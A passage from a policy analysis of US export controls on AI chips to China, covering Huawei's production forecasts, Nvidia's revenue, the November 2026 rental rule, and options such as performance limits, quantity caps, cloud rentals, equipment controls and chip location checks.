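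Steady growth is the less realistic assumption. At 60% a year, output would reach 2.25 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million that year, barely more than its 2026 total, if it relied entirely on Chinese HBM. Production with Chinese HBM would have grown about eightfold by then, from roughly 120,000 H100e, but much of that growth would only replace the foreign memory that Huawei is using up. Smuggled HBM, or more chips with slower memory like the 950PR's, would raise the total.

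Output could rise much faster after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, compared with 5.8 million at steady 60% growth. That case assumes that Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Some published estimates put their total capacity that year at 1.4 million wafers a month.

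The least supported assumption is that sales would halve China's growth. Until about 2028, output depends mostly on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM and how many good dies SMIC gets from its machines. Nvidia's sales would have little effect on either. They also wouldn't cut off chipmakers' funding, since Beijing subsidises the industry. IFP doubts that Chinese companies would expand less if Nvidia sold more, and cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would increase its production of Ascend dies by about 2.75 times during 2026.

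If Nvidia sales do lasting harm to China's chip industry, it will most likely be through software. If DeepSeek could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would spend less time improving Huawei's CANN software, and every later Ascend chip would be harder to use. China would then get less useful work from its own chips, but a count of H100 equivalents wouldn't show the loss. An estimate of displacement based only on production therefore somewhat understates the case for engagement.

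Nvidia's sales should also displace more Chinese chips once memory is less scarce. If Huawei can make the equivalent of several million H100s a year by the end of the decade, it may have to compete for buyers, and each Nvidia sale could then take the place of a Huawei sale. But Beijing limits Nvidia's sales even now, when Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand, and it will have less reason to let Nvidia compete once they can.

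## What does each policy do to Nvidia and to markets outside China?

Losing most of its direct sales to China has not visibly weakened Nvidia at home or abroad. Its revenue and research spending have grown very fast because other customers want more chips than it can make. Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export. The November 2026 rule on renting chips has so far hurt South-East Asian data centres more than Nvidia.

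Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees much more at stake. In November 2025 he said America must "be the platform of choice for every commercial business, including those in China", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had said in May that losing China would "benefit our foreign competitors in China and worldwide", according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. On this view, losing China would leave Nvidia with less money for research, and rivals that grew there would then win customers elsewhere.

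### Nvidia's money

In 2023 Kress said that China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and that a wider ban would mean a "permanent loss of opportunities" for American industry (Yuan). By February 2024, after the second round of controls, China's share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*).

Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia, though. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a table from its annual report, sorts all its revenue, including from gaming chips, by the location of customers' headquarters. Customers based in China and Hong Kong spent $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and twice as much the year after. They spent another $12.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure in 24h's *Jensen Huang xây mạng lưới chục tỷ USD né lệnh cấm*. Huang's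 claim that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China covers only restricted data-centre chips. Much of the other spending was presumably for data centres that Chinese companies use abroad.

| | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Half-year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $130.5 billion | $215.9 billion | $177.8 billion |
| From customers based in China | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion | $12.4 billion |
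| Their share of revenue | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| Research and development | $12.9 billion | $18.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Dividends and share buybacks | $34.5 billion | $41.1 billion | $45.3 billion |

The true Chinese share may be higher. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, put it at more than 20% of the company's AI computing revenue in the year to January 2026. Cingari, in *Huang Is Out of the Game*, explains how sales could be hidden in the American total. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of products in about a year, mostly from Aivres, a California server maker. Nvidia would count chips it sold to Aivres as American revenue, wherever the servers ended up. Nvidia told investors, in a filing described by Fortune (2025), that almost all the restricted computing products it bills in Singapore are for customers based in the United States,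 but this isn't very reassuring, because a customer's location doesn't show where the chips end up.

None of this has held back Nvidia's research. The company increased its research spending by 43% in the year to January 2026, while revenue from Chinese customers fell by a fifth (Nvidia, 2026). In the following half-year, it spent 62% more on research than in the same six months a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026).

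Nvidia might have spent even more on research with free access to China. If it had earned the full $50 billion that Huang thought the Chinese market was worth, and had spent 8.6% of it on research, the same share of revenue as in the year to January 2026, its research budget would have grown by $4.3 billion, or almost a quarter. But Nvidia returned more than twice its research budget to shareholders that year, so it could have paid for the extra research without those sales, though a chip designer with less cash might have had to cut back.

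The US government hasn't lost much either. Nvidia made about $60 million under the H20 licences it received in August 2025, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. A 15% share of that is $9 million. If the 25% tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best licensed quarter, it raised $600 million.

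### Does a chip for China mean one fewer for American buyers?

It usually does at the moment. In August 2026 Kress said Nvidia's revenue would grow by about 70% in its next fiscal year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia surpasses Wall Street forecasts in Q2 on strong AI chip demand*. She said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would nearly double if Nvidia could get enough supplies. Nvidia has been reserving supplies years ahead. Its purchase commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

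As long as suppliers can't expand memory and packaging capacity, an H200 made for ByteDance uses capacity that could have gone into a newer chip for Amazon. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. It is hard to see how Nvidia could honestly certify this for newly made H200s while American customers are waiting for chips that need the same memory and packaging.

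There are exceptions:

- The chips already exist and nobody else wants them. When Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and parts it had agreed to buy. Selling those to China would have cost American buyers nothing.
- China orders early enough for suppliers to expand. Nvidia says that some products take more than 12 months to make, so an order for 2028 may lead to extra production, while an order for next spring mostly takes chips from someone else.
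- American buyers are short of something other than chips. A company with no electricity for another data centre loses nothing if the chips go to China.

The chip shortage weakens the financial case for engagement. When Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere, Chinese orders add little to its revenue. If chips became plentiful after the boom, sales to China would add more to its revenue and take fewer chips from American buyers, so the economic case would be much stronger.

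### Would the new rule cost Nvidia $62 billion?

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for newer chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports both claims, citing TechCrunch. A UBS analyst thought export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* on the German investor site aktiencheck.

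Kress's reply is plausible on Nvidia's own figures. With the $130 billion it forecasts for the current quarter, Nvidia should earn about $424 billion this fiscal year. The day after the rule came out, it raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70% to about 75%, as NDTV Profit's *Momentum Is Real* reports. Comparing that with the doubling that customers' forecasts roughly implied gives:

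revenue with 75% growth: 424 × 1.75 ≈ $742 billion

revenue if it doubled: 424 × 2 = $848 billion

unmet demand: 848 − 742 = $106 billion

Even if the rule removed $62 billion of that demand, $44 billion would be left. But customers made these forecasts in August, and customers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Some buyers may also lack the buildings or electricity to take chips sooner.

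Early signs suggest that demand has limits. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) quotes an unnamed market commentary saying that unusually many used B300 systems have come up for sale since the rule, as South-East Asian operators look for Western buyers. It also quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast of a gap in data-centre orders sometime in 2027. Nvidia earns nothing when an operator resells a chip, and the resale may replace an order for a new one. If such a glut lasted, Jefferies's view would be closer to the truth than Kress's.

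### Who is selling AI chips abroad?

The little public evidence on Huawei's AI chip exports suggests that they are small. Huawei has said it is restricting sales abroad because it can't meet Chinese demand. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and exporting all of it would leave none for China.

Washington has also discouraged foreign buyers from using Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using them anywhere risked breaking American export controls, according to Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*. BIS's reason was that Huawei had probably developed or made the chips in violation of those controls. A foreign cloud company that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to heed the warning.

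Chinese cloud companies are expanding abroad, largely using American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia hardware in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). If the November rule stops this, these companies may eventually fill data centres abroad with Chinese chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, says in World Journal's *Nvidia終止對中銷售H200 川普政府25%晶片抽成沒了* that other data centres may also have to use non-Nvidia chips if they can't prove they have no Chinese customers, which would reduce Nvidia's market share. Such a switch is the most convincing way restriction could help Huawei abroad, but only once Huawei has chips to sell.

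American suppliers are in a far stronger position. Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning national AI projects, more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. Nvidia lists large projects in Japan and South Korea and 35 supercomputers under development in Europe. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US administration plans to name more than two dozen "national AI champions", including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would get faster export licences and government help abroad.

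The United States can refuse to sell chips to China and still sell them to most other countries, but those countries may not trust the supply. A government that sees licences for its neighbours' data centres change at short notice may want a second supplier, as Chinese companies did after the reversals over the H20.

### Is this 5G again?

IBTimes UK reports that Huang warned Congress that losing the lead in AI infrastructure to China would repeat America's mistake with 5G. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment by 2019, when 5G networks were starting up. Only some of the factors that helped Huawei reach that position apply to AI chips.

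| What helped Huawei in 5G | Is it true of AI chips in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Equipment as good as its rivals', often at a lower price | No. Matching one of Nvidia's best Blackwells takes 3 to 5 Ascends for inference and 8 to 10 for training |
| Access to TSMC's factories and foreign components | No, apart from a shrinking stockpile and smuggled parts |
| No American company selling complete mobile networks | No. Nvidia leads the market, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips |
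| Large orders from China's state-owned mobile operators | Partly. Beijing reserves state-funded data centres for Chinese chips |
| Loans from Chinese state banks to foreign buyers | Possible, but Huawei has few chips to sell them |
| Published standards that let its equipment work with anyone's phones | No. Most AI software is written for CUDA, which belongs to Nvidia |

Huawei's rise in 5G is also poor evidence against export controls, because it happened while American companies were free to sell Huawei components and before Washington cut it off from TSMC. Access to American technology and competition from foreign companies did not stop Huawei from overtaking its rivals. The United States was weak in 5G mainly because its own network equipment makers had been sold or gone out of business years earlier, and selling more to China would not have fixed that.

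Huang is right that a large home market can prepare a company to export. If Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, by 2030 it may have chips left over after meeting Chinese demand. Cheap loans and a package of chips, data centres and free Chinese models might then appeal to countries that can't afford Nvidia's systems. But output on that scale depends on chip-making machines and memory, so Washington has a better chance of preventing it by controlling those than by letting Nvidia sell H200s in China.

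### Chinese models on American chips

Many companies outside China already run Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia chips. Nvidia encourages this and has tuned its software for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

Suppose a hospital in Jakarta runs Qwen on its own Nvidia server. Nvidia earns money from the chips, and Alibaba gains a user whose programmers learn to work with Qwen and may later pay for Alibaba's services. Qwen's training also affects its answers on topics such as Taiwan, though the hospital can retrain the model to some extent. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch the system off. Washington could refuse to license the hospital's next server, but Alibaba can't withdraw a model that the hospital has already copied.

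This arrangement spreads American hardware and the habit of using Chinese software. That is good for Nvidia because free models give people more reasons to buy chips, but it is worse for American companies that sell access to their own models. When Huang talks about the world building on American technology, he mostly means Nvidia's technology.

Nvidia warns investors in its annual report that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models on competitors' chips. Engagement is supposed to reduce that risk by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA. But Chinese developers that want foreign users have to make their models run well on Nvidia chips anyway, because those are the chips foreign users have. DeepSeek has tuned its models for Ascend and still supports CUDA. Selling H200s in China would therefore do little to change which chips people outside China use, at least until they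 can buy Ascends in quantity.

### What the November rule costs South-East Asia

After Washington released the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, although BIS has since published some guidance.

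South-east Asia has a lot invested in data centres. Malaysia has announced 61 data-centre projects since 2023, which could need up to 8.35 gigawatts of electricity. In Thailand, approved foreign investment rose by 64% in the first nine months of 2026, with about two-thirds of it for digital infrastructure. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* takes these figures from a Jefferies report. Most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

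In Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, Ming San Soong of MBSB Research says that Malaysian data centres serving large American cloud companies should find it easier to comply with the rule than those that depend on Chinese AI companies. He expects the rule to delay chip installation first, and to affect construction only if tenants start to pull out. One bank has already declined to finance a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre would serve Alibaba among others.

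Some of this business existed only because of earlier controls. Chinese companies rented Blackwells in Malaysia because they couldn't buy them for use at home. If Washington had allowed unrestricted sales and Beijing had let the chips in, many of those data centres would probably have gone up in China instead. Large-scale engagement could therefore also take business from South-East Asia, though more gradually. The November rule does more damage because operators had already borrowed and built on the assumption that renting was legal. They had some warning. In July, Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators to get more than half their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*.

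The rule is less strict on American cloud companies than on local ones, so the American companies may take over some of the abandoned capacity. That would strengthen the American position in the region's data centres and give local governments a reason to resent the rule.

### Has China retaliated?

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry didn't say what they would be. Trump and Xi met two days later, and as of early December Beijing doesn't appear to have carried out the threat.

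Beijing will soon have an opportunity to respond, because its suspension of the wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. The November rule broke Washington's side of that bargain. If Beijing lets the suspension lapse, its response to a rule about AI chips could hurt carmakers and electronics companies in the United States and elsewhere. Beijing would also have to give up a truce it has its own reasons to keep, which may be why it has waited.

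## Could a policy between the two do better?

Most serious proposals in Washington mix restriction and engagement. They limit the quality or number of chips sold, replace sales with rentals, or aim the controls at China's factories. Some would amount to a near-total ban if they took effect now, and Congress is close to passing a law that would rule out others.

### Selling chips a fixed distance behind

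Washington could let Nvidia sell only chips that are some distance behind the best. The effect depends on whose best chip officials measure from.

The Trump administration has mostly set limits relative to Nvidia's own chips. In August 2025, as IFP noted, Trump suggested selling China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by "30% to 50%". Another option would be to allow chips two generations behind Nvidia's newest. While Blackwell was the newest, that rule would have allowed the A100, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000. Now that Nvidia sells Rubin chips, it would allow the H200, at 15,800. When Rubin's successor arrives, it would allow Blackwells such as the B300, at about 60,000. The limit would rise twelvefold in two product launches even if nothing had changed in China.

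Something similar happened with the H20 and the H200. The H20 was just within the limit BIS set in October 2023, when the chip had 15% of the processing power of Nvidia's best chip. By 2025 it had 4%, because Nvidia's best chip had improved and the limit had not changed. The H200 far exceeded that limit, but by the time Trump approved it, it had only about a quarter of a B300's processing power and could be presented as an old chip. It was still better than anything Huawei made.

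John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants to measure from China's best chip instead. His SCALE Act, set out in U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), a draft from April, would work like this:

- Nvidia could sell chips up to 10% better than the best Chinese chip, on measures such as processing power and memory bandwidth.
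- The Chinese chip counts only if a factory in China made it and production could meet at least a quarter of Chinese demand.
- If no Chinese chip qualifies, the Commerce Department must refuse every application.
- The limit can't normally fall from one year to the next.

This limit rises only when Chinese chips improve, and Huawei's newer 950 is slower than its 910C. If the 910C qualified, the limit would be a TPP of about 13,400, which excludes the H200. The H20's TPP is well below that, but it reads memory about 25% faster than the 910C, so it would fail if memory bandwidth had its own limit. If Huawei doubles its chips' performance twice by late 2028, as it plans, and can make enough of them, the TPP limit would reach about 35,000.

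For now, probably no Chinese chip would qualify. IDC's figures imply that companies shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, so a quarter of a year's demand is roughly a million chips. Huawei's most common chip, the 950PR, should reach about 750,000 this year. The SCALE Act would therefore start as a ban. This seems intended, since a 2026 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP recommends the bill as a way to stop China from importing advanced American chips while it has no large-scale alternative of its own.

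This makes some sense, because Nvidia's sales would begin only once Huawei could supply much of the market, when they would displace the most Chinese chips. But Beijing would also have the least reason to allow the sales at that point.

Officials would also have to agree on what China's best chip is. Moolenaar's 2025 letter to Lutnick treated the 910C as China's leading chip. Four months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that Huawei could meet Chinese demand only by illegally obtaining chips from Taiwan. Nvidia would gain from a high estimate of what Huawei can make, because that would raise the limit on Nvidia's sales.

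Congress has also considered limits that don't change for a set time, such as the 30-month freeze in the SAFE Chips Act. A fixed limit is easier to enforce and gives companies more certainty, but Congress has to decide again when it expires.

### Capping the quantity

The January 2026 rule caps China's purchases of a chip at 50% of what American customers have received. That sounds modest, but the American market is so much larger than China's own production that even a small share of it is a lot of compute for China. A cap lets in more than China makes for itself whenever:

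cap > Chinese output ÷ US sales

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to make 880,000. If three-quarters of Nvidia's chips stay in the United States, that is about 17 million, and the break-even cap, at which allowed exports to China equal Huawei's output, is 0.88 ÷ 17, or about 5%. A 10% cap on all Nvidia chips would allow 1.7 million H100e, nearly twice Huawei's output. On IFP's older forecast for 2026, which covers all American and Chinese chipmakers, the break-even cap is only about 3%. The allowance also grows whenever American companies buy more chips, even if Chinese production does not increase.

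The January cap applies to each chip separately, so it allows much less than half of all Nvidia's sales, but it was still generous. If the nearly 900,000 chips that Washington had licensed by May were all H200s, they would match Huawei's expected output for the whole year. Beijing, not the cap, kept most of them out of China.

Moolenaar proposed capping China's total compute instead, including the chips it makes itself. In his letter, he suggested 10% of the American total, while the SCALE Act would set the cap at 5% and count rented chips too. By Epoch AI's figures, China already has about 14% as much compute as the United States, before counting rentals, so either cap would leave no room for sales. Such a cap would also work against the aim of taking customers from Huawei, because Nvidia's allowance would shrink as Huawei's output grew.

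Any cap on sales depends on officials being willing to enforce its conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer told congressional investigators that the company had shown the proposed licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and that Kessler of BIS asked the lawyer to summarise them on a call with government agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any changes. The department said it routinely consults licence applicants and that the final conditions protected national security. The same article cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October.

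### Renting instead of selling

As Lennart Heim argued, an American cloud company that rents chips to a Chinese firm can see who the firm is and cut it off at once. Moolenaar's letter gave a more detailed version of this approach, in which American clouds would rent Chinese customers chips no better than those Nvidia could sell them. The clouds would check each customer's identity, log every job, and refuse military users and anyone trying to train a leading model.

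The last condition matters because cutting off a customer doesn't take back a model it has already trained. A cloud company has a fair chance of noticing a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. A customer could split the run among several clouds, but that would make it much slower because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Smaller experiments are much harder to tell apart from ordinary business.

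Most of the renting that worried Washington did not work this way. The committee's report cites press accounts of ByteDance using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani. The build-out cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal. A supplier that small depends on its customer and is unlikely to cut it off or report it. By 2026 the committee had turned against renting and wanted to bar Chinese companies from using controlled chips through the cloud.

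The November rule doesn't go that far, since BIS can still license large rentals. BIS could refuse operators like Aolani and approve American clouds that keep job logs and limit the size of training runs. This would preserve more leverage than the H200 sales did. Beijing might tolerate it, since Chinese officials seem content for the country's companies to use American chips abroad. The companies may be less keen, because an American competitor could watch their research.

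The main drawback of renting is that it gives Chinese developers good chips straight away, in the large clusters they most need. It would also take little business from Huawei, because Beijing reserves much of the work inside China for domestic chips.

Washington could offer the same kind of access to other countries but not to China. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends supplying partners with good but not leading-edge compute while denying China anything that would give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. That could win the United States influence in countries such as Brazil and India, but not over Chinese developers.

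### Selling chips but not the machines to make them

Another approach is to sell China chips while making it harder for China to produce its own. Chinese companies would then buy American chips because they could not make their own, and a threat to stop selling would hurt more. Few people propose both measures together. Moolenaar comes closest, because he wrote the SCALE Act and co-sponsored the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making machines.

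These controls still have large gaps. China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024, according to the committee's report. The Dutch company ASML sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print circuits and are one step below the most advanced machines. China's share of those sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Many restrictions apply only to named Chinese companies, so a factory that isn't on the list can buy the machines.

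The MATCH Act would ban sales of DUV machines to anyone in China and put tighter restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology. An earlier version would have banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have softened this to require American permission. Servicing matters because SMIC makes its best chips on machines it already has.

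In the earlier illustration of displacement, China's output grew by 60% a year and totaled 13.9 million H100e over five years. If the package's tighter controls on machines and memory kept output at its first-year level, the total would be 4.4 million. Nvidia could then sell China 1.9 million H100e a year without raising its five-year total above 13.9 million. But for the first four years China would have more compute than it would have built by itself, and controls are unlikely to stop growth completely. Someone who cares only about limiting Chinese AI would tighten the controls and skip the sales. The sales make sense only if the leverage or revenue is worth the extra compute. Beijing would also have to let the chips in.

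Opponents fear that foreign companies will remove American technology from their products. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. This is a reasonable warning about chip-making machines, since the MATCH Act would give ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to remove American parts too. The comparison fits AI chips less well. He writes that China is "flooding the market", but his evidence is Huawei's shipments within China, where Huawei can't meet demand.

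### Keeping the ban and tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act would keep the limits on sales and make smuggling harder. A U.S. Congress (2025) draft gave the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips, before export, have some means of verifying their location. The current version would also accept a system for monitoring inventory.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

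maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away from it. A chip supposed to be in southern Malaysia should reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. If the smuggler disconnects the chip, officials would know that it had stopped replying but not where it was.

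DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly waited for inspectors to leave before taking the servers apart, which repeated checks would help prevent. If checks had stopped half of the smuggling in 2025, China would have received about 240,000 fewer H100e, more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Checks would do much less to stop a single developer from training a good model, since a few thousand Blackwells may be enough. They also wouldn't help with chips that have already reached China.

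The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia has since weakened that objection by saying on 30 November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. The cost to the government would also be small, at an estimated $12 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

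A more lasting problem is trust. Chinese officials already suspected that the H20 could track its users, so a legal requirement for tracking would make American chips harder to sell in China. Losing those sales doesn't matter if the policy is to ban them anyway. But buyers in other countries may also object to tracking, and Egan warns that worries about relying on American technology could increase demand for alternatives.

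### Where the bills stand

As of 5 December 2026, none of these bills is law. Three are close to becoming law because congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill.

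The AI Overwatch Act has changed the most. The original gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). This was a weak check because a president can veto such a resolution. The new version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, but a later account in The Business Times says it would last at least 18 months. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

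The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle some of the legal doubts about the November rule, isn't one of the three. The House passed it on 12 January, according to U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, a copy of the congressional log, gives the vote and shows the bill with the Senate Banking Committee.

| Bill | Progress in Congress | In the NDAA deal? |
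|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) | House committee approved the original 42–2 in January | Yes, revised |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | House committee approved it 42–0 in March | Yes |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | House committee approved it in April | Yes, with softer servicing rules |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | House passed it 369–22 in January | No |
| SCALE Act (H.R. 8306) | Moolenaar introduced it in April | No |

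The deal could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The White House helped write the Overwatch Act's provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the deal fails, Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* expects stricter controls to be high on the agenda of the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January.

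### The options on the four measures

This table compares each option with a simple ban on chip sales, enforced about as well as the controls have been so far. The entries for sales apply only if Beijing lets the chips in.

| Option | Chinese AI capability | Chinese chip industry | US leverage | US position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tied to Nvidia's newest chip | Higher, and rising with each generation | Little effect until Huawei has chips to spare | Some, over individual companies | More revenue if chips become plentiful |
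| Limit tied to Huawei's best chip | No change now, slightly higher later | May lose customers later | Little, because buyers could switch | Little change |
| Cap set as a share of US sales | Higher, possibly by more than China's own output | Little effect at first | Some, if the cap is large | More revenue if chips become plentiful |
| Rental from American clouds | Higher, but Washington can end it | Little effect | The most of any option | American clouds gain, Asian operators lose |
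| Chip sales with tighter equipment controls | Higher for several years, then possibly lower | Much weaker | More than from sales alone | Toolmakers lose sales, and allies may resent it |
| Ban with location checks | Lower | Little effect | Little, but better information | Some buyers may distrust American chips |
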